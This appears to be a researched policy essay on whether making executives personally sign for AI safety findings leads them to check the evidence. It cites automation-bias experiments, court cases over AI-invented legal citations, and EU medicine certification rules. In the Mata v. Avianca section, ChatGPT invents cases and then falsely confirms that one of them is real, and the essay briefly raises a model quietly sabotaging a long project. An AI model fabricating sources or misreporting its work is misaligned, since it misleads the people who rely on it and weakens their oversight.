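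Adding a second person may not solve the problem either. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Sarbanes-Oxley requires two signatures on the accounts, but two executives who read the same summary may make the same mistake.

### Who is asking, and when

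In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research on accountability and concluded that only some kinds make people think harder. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how people reached their decision, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

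A certifying executive meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Does a certifying executive meet it? |
|---|---|
| Told before forming an opinion | Partly. She knows all year that she will have to sign, but may have committed herself to a launch before the evidence arrives |
| Audience's views unknown | Mostly not. She knows that investors want the launch, and can guess what a regulator wants to read |
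| Audience cares about the process | Depends on the law. A reasonable-steps standard examines it, while strict liability looks at the outcome |
| Audience is well informed | Uncertain. Few regulators have much experience of judging AI-produced safety evidence |
| Audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Yes |

The first two conditions matter because, without them, people can cope with accountability in easier ways than thinking. Those who know what the audience believes can adopt its view, and those who have already committed themselves can put their effort into defending what they did. Suppose a chief executive tells investors in March that a model will launch in May, and receives the safety file in late April. Having to justify herself may lead her to collect arguments for the launch instead of looking for reasons to delay it. She would then do more work without being any more likely to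 find a flaw.

Known audiences seem to affect working managers as well as students. *Do the Right Thing* is a study of staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always make them emphasise the most accurate information, and it could push them towards information acceptable to the people they answered to. An executive who signs off AI deployments answers to a board and investors every week and to a regulator perhaps once a year, so it is not obvious whose approval she will have in mind when she reads the file.

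In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) points out that audiences with unknown views are rare outside the laboratory. Wilkins also notes that earlier experiments usually had a researcher with some authority in the room, whereas people at work mostly use automation unsupervised. In Wilkins's study, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner and no experimenter supervising. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. With 11 measures in such a small study, some differences could easily be due to chance.

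Accountability can also make judgement worse. Hall (2015), in a review of research on accountability at work, notes that it has both reduced and amplified biases, and lists studies linking it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Tetlock and Richard Boettger demonstrated one of the amplified biases in 1989. They gave people useful evidence for a prediction, mixed with irrelevant details. The details made everybody's predictions less extreme, but the effect was stronger in people who had to justify themselves, because they were trying to take everything into account, including things they should have ignored. An anxious executive reading a 186-page report might similarly give too little weight to one alarming test result because of 40 pages of minor reassurances.

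### Answering for the process or the outcome

Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people made better-calibrated judgements when they expected to justify how they reached them (process accountability). Expecting to be evaluated only on how the decision turned out (outcome accountability) did not help in the same way. This makes sense, because people who must explain their reasoning have a reason to think the decision through, while people who are only told to be right may worry without knowing what to do differently.

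In law, the reasonable-steps standard is close to process accountability and strict liability is close to outcome accountability. These experiments therefore support a reasonable-steps standard, as do Polinsky and Shavell. But as the arithmetic in the previous section showed, that standard can also reward a poor check that looks good on paper. The experiments may understate this danger. A student who expects one interview with a psychologist can do little to prepare except think, but a company that expects the same inquiry every year can have its lawyers draft the answers in advance.

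In the experiments, everyone in the accountable group expected to have to explain themselves. Regulators, however, usually ask about an executive's process only after something has gone wrong, as they did with Carlos Abarca at TSB.

### Ten cents for a wrong answer

Language models can answer nearly any question fluently, including questions they should decline. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how this affects people in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let participants decline any question. Some participants could also get advice from a language model. The researchers had chosen a model and a set of questions for which the advice was almost always wrong. (Several newer models often answered all but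 the hardest question correctly.)

In the first two experiments, which had no financial penalty, people without AI declined 36 and 44 per cent of the questions. With AI available, they declined 6 and 3 per cent.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows how these incentives changed the behaviour of people who had AI advice.

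| Experiment | Requests for AI advice, out of six | Questions declined | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told about the money once, at the start | 5.44 → 4.93 | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminded before every question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminded, with AI advice always shown | Not applicable | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Even a tiny penalty made people consult the AI less and get more answers right. Supporters of personal liability can fairly cite this, but the penalty only partly offset the harm from having AI. In the second of these experiments, people with money at stake got 16 per cent of answers right with AI and 27 per cent without it. Those with AI were wrong on roughly three quarters of the questions and lost about six cents a question on average, a loss they could have avoided by declining every question.

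Confidence was a large part of the problem. The first of these experiments also asked people how sure they were. With money at stake, average confidence was 73.5 for people with AI and 37.7 for people without it, although those with AI were correct about half as often. Someone who feels sure has little reason to decline, whatever the penalty for a mistake. An executive who feels sure that a file is sound may likewise conclude that the threat of a ban does not concern her.

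The penalty clearly raised the number of refusals only in the experiments where the researchers reminded people of the money before each question, so the reminders may have helped. But the researchers also stopped asking about confidence when they added the reminders, so the reminders may not be the reason.

These results are weaker evidence about checking than they seem. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, anything that made people ignore it was likely to improve their accuracy. Indiscriminately ignoring an AI grader that is right 95 per cent of the time would do harm. A signer has to pick out the few wrong verdicts, and the experiment did not test that skill. Other researchers have varied the AI's accuracy. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found in 2026 that people who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate but more confident, and that incentives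 did not eliminate the pattern.

### Doctors told that they were responsible

An experiment with doctors more closely resembled the situation of a professional who has to approve an AI's conclusion. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases. For each case, the doctor made a diagnosis, saw the diagnosis and reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and could then change her own diagnosis if the two disagreed. The researchers varied only what they told the doctors about responsibility.

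| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The study was small, and the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10, but the result does not support the idea that telling doctors they are fully responsible is enough. Sharing the responsibility may have made doctors worse, although that difference could be chance. Reminding them at the moment of disagreement helped considerably.

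The doctors with reminders agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the fully responsible group did, and about as often as those who shared responsibility. Their success therefore didn't come from resisting the AI, and they must have been better at choosing when to change their minds. Liu and Wu did not measure checking directly, so they can't show how the doctors made that choice.

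There are reasons to be careful with the large gain. The doctors were held responsible only by a statement on a screen, with no patient and no lawsuit. The paper also reports that 105 doctors were assigned by simple randomisation and that nine were then excluded for failing attention checks, which left exactly 24 in each of the four groups. Chance would produce such an even split about one time in a thousand, so the platform may have balanced the groups in a way the paper does not describe. Researchers should repeat the study with more doctors before lawmakers base a law on it.

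If the result holds, it depends on the doctors having made their own diagnoses before they saw the AI's, which let them notice disagreements. A chief executive who opens a finished safety file usually has no earlier judgment of her own to compare it with.

She also lacks a doctor's training, which seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers did not vary accountability, but their results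 show how far a short run of good advice can mislead people who know the subject well.

### Looking, and then believing the machine anyway

A penalty might make a signer look at evidence without making her act on it. The philosophy paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, people follow the system without checking contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong kind, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper compares the weak kind to negligence.

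An executive shows the weak kind if she never reads the appendix where a human tester disagreed with the AI grader. She shows the strong kind if she reads it and decides that the grader is probably right. Accountability should help with the weak kind, because she only has to read the appendix. It may do little about the strong kind, and could make it worse if "I followed the most accurate system available" sounds like a better defence than "I overruled it on a hunch".

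Sometimes she would be right to defer. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is much more capable than its user, the user may intervene too much and make the results worse. Observers such as managers may then blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. A regulator who made this mistake would teach signers to overrule good graders just for the sake of it.

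The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. In a company, correcting an AI-produced file can require weeks of new tests and delay a launch, and the person who decides usually thinks well of AI.

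### Does signing make people more honest?

For nearly a decade, there seemed to be good evidence that a signature could change behaviour by itself. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form instead of at the bottom, supposedly because signing first reminded them of their morals before they could cheat. Two of their three experiments took place in a laboratory. In the third, car insurance customers reported how far they had driven, and those who signed first reported about 10 per cent more miles, which could raise their premiums. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

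In 2020, Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and all five of the original researchers reported five variations on the experiment, with 4,559 participants, and one close repetition, with another 1,235. Signing first had no effect on honesty in any of them.

The following year, the bloggers at Data Colada examined the insurance data and concluded that somebody had fabricated them. Real drivers' annual mileages cluster around a typical figure, with fewer people at the extremes. In these data, the mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. In 2023, the same bloggers also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments.

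This study has been discredited and no longer supports putting the signature first, but that does not show that signing is useless. The comparison was between signing at the top of a form and signing at the bottom, so both groups in the 2020 comparison signed. The studies also tested whether people were honest about facts they already knew, such as their own mileage. Even if the original result had been genuine, it would not have shown that a signature makes people check someone else's work. The research on British audit partners who sign by name is more relevant, despite its problems.

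Direct evidence on signing for an AI's output is thin. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 292 medical students and doctors descriptions of an imaginary AI system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Participants saw the system as a greater threat to their professional identity when it required their signature on decisions based on its output. The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether they would have checked the predictions.

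Ackerhans and colleagues also mention earlier research on electronic prescriptions, in which required signatures frustrated staff at first but became less of a barrier over time. This may be because staff learned to check quickly or because they learned to sign without thinking.

### From ten cents to ten years in prison

Experimenters cannot threaten participants with severe penalties such as prison, so participants in these studies faced only an awkward interview or the loss of a few cents. A chief executive facing a ban has much more to lose. She also has weeks to review the output and a staff to help her, while the participants worked alone with little time. Both differences suggest that the experiments could understate the effect of a serious penalty.

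But the laboratory penalties were certain. Each wrong answer in the film quiz cost 10 cents, whereas an executive who signs a flawed file will probably never be penalised for it. Peter Jensen's case took 11 years. People may treat a small chance of a distant disaster as no chance. A severe penalty may also lead them to put their effort into protecting themselves. Lawyers can lose their licences for misleading a court, but some have still filed citations that an AI invented.

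The experiments also don't show whether accountability would still make people check carefully the tenth time they sign off. Most lasted a single session, and Wilkins notes that nobody knew how long the effects last. Liu and Wu worry that doctors might start to ignore the reminders that worked well over ten cases. British firms already describe some of their yearly certificates as a formality.

The participants also encountered errors far more often than an executive would. Skitka's aid failed in 12 of 100 events, and the radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions among 50, so those who checked soon found errors. If 2 per cent of safety files contain a serious flaw, as in the earlier example, an executive who signs one file a year will get a flawed one about every 50 years.

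## What has happened where professionals sign for work that AI produced?

Lawyers already regularly sign for AI-produced work, and they can lose money, clients or their licence over a false court filing. Since 2023, courts have nevertheless caught hundreds of American lawyers relying on material that an AI system invented or distorted, mostly citations that anyone could have looked up for free. A personal penalty therefore does not guarantee that signers check. It may still have made many other lawyers check, but the mistakes they caught before filing don't become public.

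### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in federal courts, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge and belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the decision in the best-known case about AI-invented citations, quotes this wording. Because the rule requires a reasonable inquiry, honest belief alone is not enough. No version of SB 1047 attached a reasonable-steps standard like this to a signature.

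Under an older version of the rule, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a signature also certified that the signer "has read" the document. The current rule omits those words, but a lawyer would struggle to defend an inquiry that did not include reading what she signed.

Under Rule 11, the court can punish the signer, and normally holds her law firm responsible too, but only as far as necessary to deter a repetition. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, as Florida Justice explains. If the judge raises the matter instead, the court may require proof of bad faith, as a New York federal court did in a case described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). An honest lawyer who didn't check her brief, but withdrew it promptly,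 might therefore escape punishment under Rule 11.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings while Schwartz did the work.

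Their firm's research service gave Schwartz little access to federal cases. He assumed ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and asked it for cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy extends the deadline. ChatGPT made some up. Schwartz could not find the full text of one, *Varghese*, but relied on it anyway.

LoDuca signed the resulting document under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. He had read it for style and grammar, but he had not opened any of the cases or asked Schwartz about his research, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it.

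In April, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz wrote an affidavit for him, attached excerpts ChatGPT had generated, and took it to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away. LoDuca looked it over and signed it. The *Varghese* excerpt began as a claim about a man's death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Another of the fake decisions cited itself as precedent.

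In May, Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. Schwartz said he then asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that it was. On 25 May, the lawyers admitted what had happened. On 22 June, Castel fined the two men and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" (wilful blindness) and false statements to the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April.

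LoDuca was in much the same position as an executive given a finished safety file to sign. He trusted the person who prepared the filing, and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were fake. If so, his first signature was not perjury, and the threat of perjury gave him no reason to read any of the cases. Rule 11 did give him a reason, but he still didn't read them. ChatGPT was only three months old at the time, so a lawyer might reasonably not have known that it invented cases. Later signers had much less excuse because *Mata* had been widely publicized.

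### More than 2,300 decisions

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions worldwide that deal with material AI invented or distorted. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

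The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October, of which 59 per cent involved people representing themselves and 39 per cent involved lawyers. People who represent themselves may never have heard of Rule 11 and have no licence to lose, so lawyers are the better test. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

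The worldwide quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin has logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The fall will probably shrink as he finds more decisions. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he had found only 117 fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before the fourth quarter. Courts also take months to deal with a bad filing.

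Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI models and tools. If he is right, it is good for courts but does not suggest that signers have become more careful. The fall could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on real decisions that other courts had set aside, and a brief with these errors can look normal.

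### Signing without reading

Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a later New York case in which, as in *Mata*, the signer had hardly looked at the document. The lawyer let other people use his login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief with his typed signature still contained an AI tool's introduction to its "revised and more coherent version of the text". The court punished the lawyer and his client in September 2025 and restricted further filings. The client then filed many more motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication. The court considered these motions part of years of abusive litigation, so the client was hardly typical, but the first penalty plainly had not stopped the client.

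In another New York case, *Flycatcher*, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. After the judge demanded an explanation, he filed a response with another false citation, and then a proposed brief with another invented case. The extra rounds of AI review did not make up for the lack of an independent check. AI developers run the same risk when their models review each other's work.

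### A $3,000 median

Courts have reacted to these mistakes in very different ways.

| Case | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Prince Global Holdings* (2026) | The large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion with invented and misquoted cases, which opposing lawyers noticed | The firm apologised and corrected it; the database listed no penalty in April |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | A lawyer was not forthcoming when the court asked about false citations | $2,500 |
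| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | A lawyer found the problem before a hearing, said nothing and later blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *United States v. Farris* (2026) | A lawyer relied on CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to lawyers | Removal from the case without pay, and referral to the bar |
| *Flycatcher* (2026) | A lawyer kept filing invented cases after warnings | The client lost the case by default; the lawyer owed $38,878 in fees and costs |
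| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | Lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them | $110,204 |

Heavy penalties are unusual, even after a court has noticed the problem. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 158 (about a quarter) recorded a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Many others ended in a warning. Some cases were still open, and the payments include opponents' legal fees.

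Judges also punish lawyers for how they respond after an error is found. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in June 2026 when it fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Treating lawyers more leniently when they admit fault is a sensible way to encourage honesty once somebody has spotted an error. But it also gives a lawyer who plans to apologise if caught less reason to check her filing beforehand, because she can expect a smaller penalty.

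### The missing denominator

None of these figures is an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, including those with no mistakes or with mistakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin warns that his database does not track all fake citations. He told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more", according to MPR News (2025).

AI use has also grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If lawyers used AI on ten times as many filings and checked each one twice as carefully, the number of bad filings could still rise fivefold. The jump from 14 lawyer cases to 207 is therefore compatible with penalties having had a substantial effect. Charlotin now thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. (He has built a tool for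 detecting false citations, so he has no obvious reason to play the problem down.)

Researchers can get closer to a rate of fake references in science, where they can count all the papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references in papers from 2025. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these. A Columbia University study found fake references in one in 435 papers in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *False citing*). Scientists sign their papers without anything like Rule 11, so a similar rate for lawyers would be an interesting comparison, although the two groups use AI differently.

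### The easiest errors to catch

Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, runs a free website where anyone can enter a citation to see whether the case exists. Its software for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Schwartz knew in 2023 that free sites like this existed.

Other mistakes take more work to detect. Checking whether a real case supports an argument requires reading it, and checking whether it is still good law usually requires a paid service. A bad concession may be visible only to a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. Invented citations may be the largest group partly because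 they are the easiest for an opponent to prove.

A safety finding is more like the bad concession, because an executive cannot look up whether "this model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons" is true. Some lawyers skip a check that takes a minute, so a personal penalty alone probably won't make every executive carry out one that takes weeks. An executive has a larger staff than a lawyer and faces the threat of a ban, but these help only if she suspects that the file needs checking.

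### A signature for every batch of medicine

The European Union's rules for releasing medicines look much more like approval of an AI release. Every manufacturer of medicines must have at least one Qualified Person, a named professional with prescribed scientific training and practical experience. No batch can go on sale until a Qualified Person certifies it. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, she is responsible for ensuring that each batch complies with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice, the EU's quality rules for making medicines. National authorities enforce these duties and can suspend her from the role.

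She cannot make and test every batch herself. The European Commission's guideline on certification, *Annex 16* (2015), divides her duties into two groups. She must personally ensure a few things, such as that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification and that somebody records it in a register. Another 21 responsibilities cover most of the substance, including the starting materials, manufacturing and testing. She can delegate this work and rely on the company's quality systems, but she should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", as quoted in *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*.

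That condition is close to what the PRA expected of Carlos Abarca at TSB. The Qualified Person must understand the laboratory and have a continuing reason to trust it, but she does not have to repeat its work. NSF-DBA, a consultancy that commented on the draft guideline, quotes a requirement that she know in detail the steps she takes responsibility for. A chief executive who signs for an AI model may have no comparable expertise.

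The regime is more useful as a model for organising a release decision than as proof that a personal signature protects patients, because inspectors, laboratory tests and manufacturing records also protect them and would do so even if nobody signed.

### The draft rules on AI in medicine factories

European regulators are now deciding how much of this work software can do. Under the current Annex 11 on computerised systems, which dates from 2011, a system used to record batch certification should let only Qualified Persons certify and should record who did so. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. According to Maruccia's *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*, the draft Annex 11 is 19 pages long, up from five, and gives much more detail on matters such as overseeing suppliers, testing systems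 and recording changes to data.

The draft Annex 22 is stricter about AI than any of the AI laws described earlier. According to *Annex 22* (2025), a summary on an industry blog, it covers only models that are static (they do not keep learning once in use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Under the draft, companies should not use other models, including large language models, for critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They could use them for less important work if a qualified person (in the ordinary sense) took responsibility for checking the output.

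Even a permitted model would have to pass tests on data its developers had not used to train it and perform at least as well as the process it replaced. A company might therefore use a fixed image-recognition model to look for particles in vials, after comparing it with human inspectors, but the company could not have a chatbot decide whether the vials were safe.

Neither annex was final as of the latest reports. IntuitionLabs (2026) found in August that no adopted text had replaced the draft Annex 22. The European Medicines Agency aimed to give the Commission a final version in the last quarter of 2026, according to Scilife, but nobody had announced when it would take effect. The regulators received many comments, and the restriction on language models could change.

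If the draft rule survives, a Qualified Person would not have to decide whether to trust a language model's assessment of anything critical, because her file should not contain one. AI developers could not easily copy this rule, because human graders could not get through as many test conversations as language models can. The draft shows how cautious regulators can be about such evidence in an industry with long experience of personal certification.

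### Three signatures compared

How much a personal penalty can achieve depends on how much work it takes to check the evidence, how soon somebody discovers an error, and how likely the signer is to suffer for it.

| | Court filing | Batch of medicine | AI model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | About a minute for an invented case; a careful read for a misused one | Laboratory tests against a written specification | Possibly weeks of expert work, without a clear answer |
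| Speed of discovery | Two weeks in *Mata*, but some errors go unnoticed | Often before sale; otherwise after complaints, inspections or later tests | Unpredictable, and perhaps only after serious harm |
| Certainty of sanction | Uncertain and usually mild, even after a court notices | Depends on national authorities | No specific personal penalty under the main AI laws in California, New York or the EU |

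An AI release does worst in every row. A legislature could change the last row by passing a law with personal penalties, but the other two depend mostly on the evidence and who examines it.

Courts have an advantage in discovering errors because the opposing side has a reason to look for them. Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases Mata's side cited because their client wanted to win, and Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents had the same reason to read its motion closely. No opponent checks a company's AI safety file this way, although outside testers such as METR do some of the work. Medicine relies less on an opponent because the manufacturer has to test each batch against limits that regulators approved in advance, so the Qualified Person does not need to debate how little of the active ingredient is too little. Few findings about an AI model's dangers come with such a clear limit.

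## How could a certification be written so that the signer has to engage with the evidence?

A legislature can choose what the signer has to state, though it cannot make an AI safety finding as easy to check as a case citation. The choice matters because signers prepare mainly for claims that a prosecutor could later show to be false.

Suppose that a company wants to release a model after an AI judge has scored 2,300 test conversations and found nothing alarming. The law could require the chief executive to sign any of these statements:

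- "The model is safe."
- "To my knowledge, this report is accurate."
- "I carried out or directed these checks, with these results."

### Safe, accurate or checked

| Statement | What would make it false | Could a prosecutor prove that? | What the signer would probably do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is safe" | An unacceptable risk, however the law defines one | Rarely before an accident, because experts disagree about the risk | Ask lawyers what "safe" means, or refuse to sign |
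| "To my knowledge, this report is accurate" | An error that she knew about | Only with a witness or document showing what she knew | Ask whether anybody knows of a problem, or avoid asking |
| "I carried out or directed these checks, with these results" | A check that never happened, or had a different result | Often, from logs, messages and the people involved | Get the checks done |

Every capable model carries some risk, so a careful executive could hardly swear that hers is safe, but a careless one could sign and later argue about what "safe" means.

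California uses the "to my knowledge" wording for health-care organisations' accounts. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Form of Authentication*, an official certifies under penalty of perjury that, to the best of her knowledge and information, she believes every amount is correct. Outside consultants cannot sign for her, but, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, she can sign truthfully without having asked any questions.

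To sign the statement about checks honestly, the executive has to make sure the checks are done. A prosecutor would not need an AI expert to show that nobody had rerun a test. To prove perjury, he would also have to show that she knew nobody had, which is easy if she claimed to have done the check herself and harder if an engineer lied to her. The engineer should therefore sign for the result too.

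This statement can be true even of a dangerous model. An executive could honestly certify that her staff had re-examined 149 of the judge's results and found 12 wrong, and release the model anyway. She could also choose checks that were unlikely to find problems. The law would need to set a minimum list of checks and require her to explain why the results justified the release.

Election officials in California already certify something like this. After they hand-check a random sample of ballots, the California Code of Regulations' *Certification of Contest Results and Reporting of Audit Results* requires them to report the type of audit, the number of rounds of sampling and the final measured risk for each contest. They can do this without understanding the software in the voting machines.

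New York's financial regulator also ties the signature to evidence. Under NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), a financial company must certify each year that it materially complied with the cybersecurity rules, based on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" that compliance. The company's top executive and its head of information security both sign, and the company keeps the records for five years. The law firm BakerHostetler, in *Are You Ready for It?*, interprets the signatures as also certifying that both signers reviewed the supporting material.

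Under the New York rule, a company that did not comply can sign a different form, which acknowledges the failure, lists the sections the company broke and gives a timetable for fixing the problem. BakerHostetler explains that under the previous version, a company that discovered any failure could not certify, no matter how minor it was or how quickly the company fixed it. An AI law could include a similar form, so that an executive who found a flaw would not have to choose between lying and cancelling the launch. But if acknowledging a serious flaw had no consequences, the form would become a way to release flawed models. The acknowledgement could instead delay the release briefly while a regulator looked at the problem.

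### Re-examining 149 results

The most useful check to require is probably a human review of a random sample of the judge's results. As with an AI adviser's verdicts, n randomly chosen results will all be right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the share that is wrong. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error, this must be no more than 5 per cent, so the reviewer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

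That is 149 results if 2 per cent are wrong and 299 if 1 per cent are wrong. At ten minutes each, the work takes about 25 or 50 hours. A chief executive won't do this herself, but two engineers could finish the smaller sample in under two days. (With only 2,300 results in total, they could manage with slightly fewer, about 144.)

She could then certify that two engineers who had not built the judge re-examined 149 results, chosen at random after the judge had finished, and found no errors. This would be good evidence that fewer than 2 per cent of the results are wrong, but it would not show that all of them are right. If 1 per cent (23 results) were wrong, the engineers would still find no errors more than one time in five.

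The calculation assumes that the sample is random, so the people who want the release must not choose it. It also assumes that the engineers always recognise an error. If 2 per cent of the results are wrong and the engineers notice only half of those, they need a sample of 299 to have the same chance of catching one. If people overlook the flaw too, no sample is large enough. The engineers should score each conversation before they see the judge's verdict, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

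Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling. If only three of the 2,300 results wrongly pass a dangerous answer, the engineers would have to re-examine about 1,450 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. This would take one person about six working weeks. A company could do better by reviewing every conversation about the worst dangers, such as biological weapons, and sampling the rest.

Even reviewing all 2,300 conversations would not reveal a missing test. If nobody wrote a scenario in which the model could quietly sabotage a long project, the judge might have scored every conversation correctly and the file would still contain no evidence about sabotage. So somebody has to consider whether the tests support the conclusion.

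### Could she swear that she understands?

Some certifications include an explicit statement that the signer understands the risks or findings. Heads of California state agencies sign the California Department of Technology's *Information Security and Privacy Program Compliance Certification* (2023), which includes the words "I fully understand the potential impacts" of leaving security risks unaddressed. Coalfire's *What is going on with cybersecurity certification in California* describes draft rules from the state's privacy regulator under which a board member or top executive of a business would certify having reviewed and understood the findings of a cybersecurity audit.

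The later rule's attestation, quoted by the compliance website myctrl.tools, concerns conduct that an investigator can check. The executive declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true and that the business has not tried to influence the auditor's decisions. LexBlog notes that the executive is not promising perfect security. A prosecutor could look for emails pressing the auditor to soften a finding, but would find it very hard to prove that an executive had not understood a finding.

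*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes making understanding testable. The person deciding on a release would write a "Personal Understanding Statement" claiming that she understands enough to make that decision. She would mark which parts of the safety argument she could defend herself and which she was taking on trust, and justify that trust. She would also list what she did not understand and whether her decision depended on it.

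The certification could test the signer's understanding by requiring her to defend the argument without AI help and to respond to a plausible AI answer that contains a logical flaw. She might also have to predict how the argument would change if one piece of evidence were weaker, which would probably be hard for an executive who had read only a summary.

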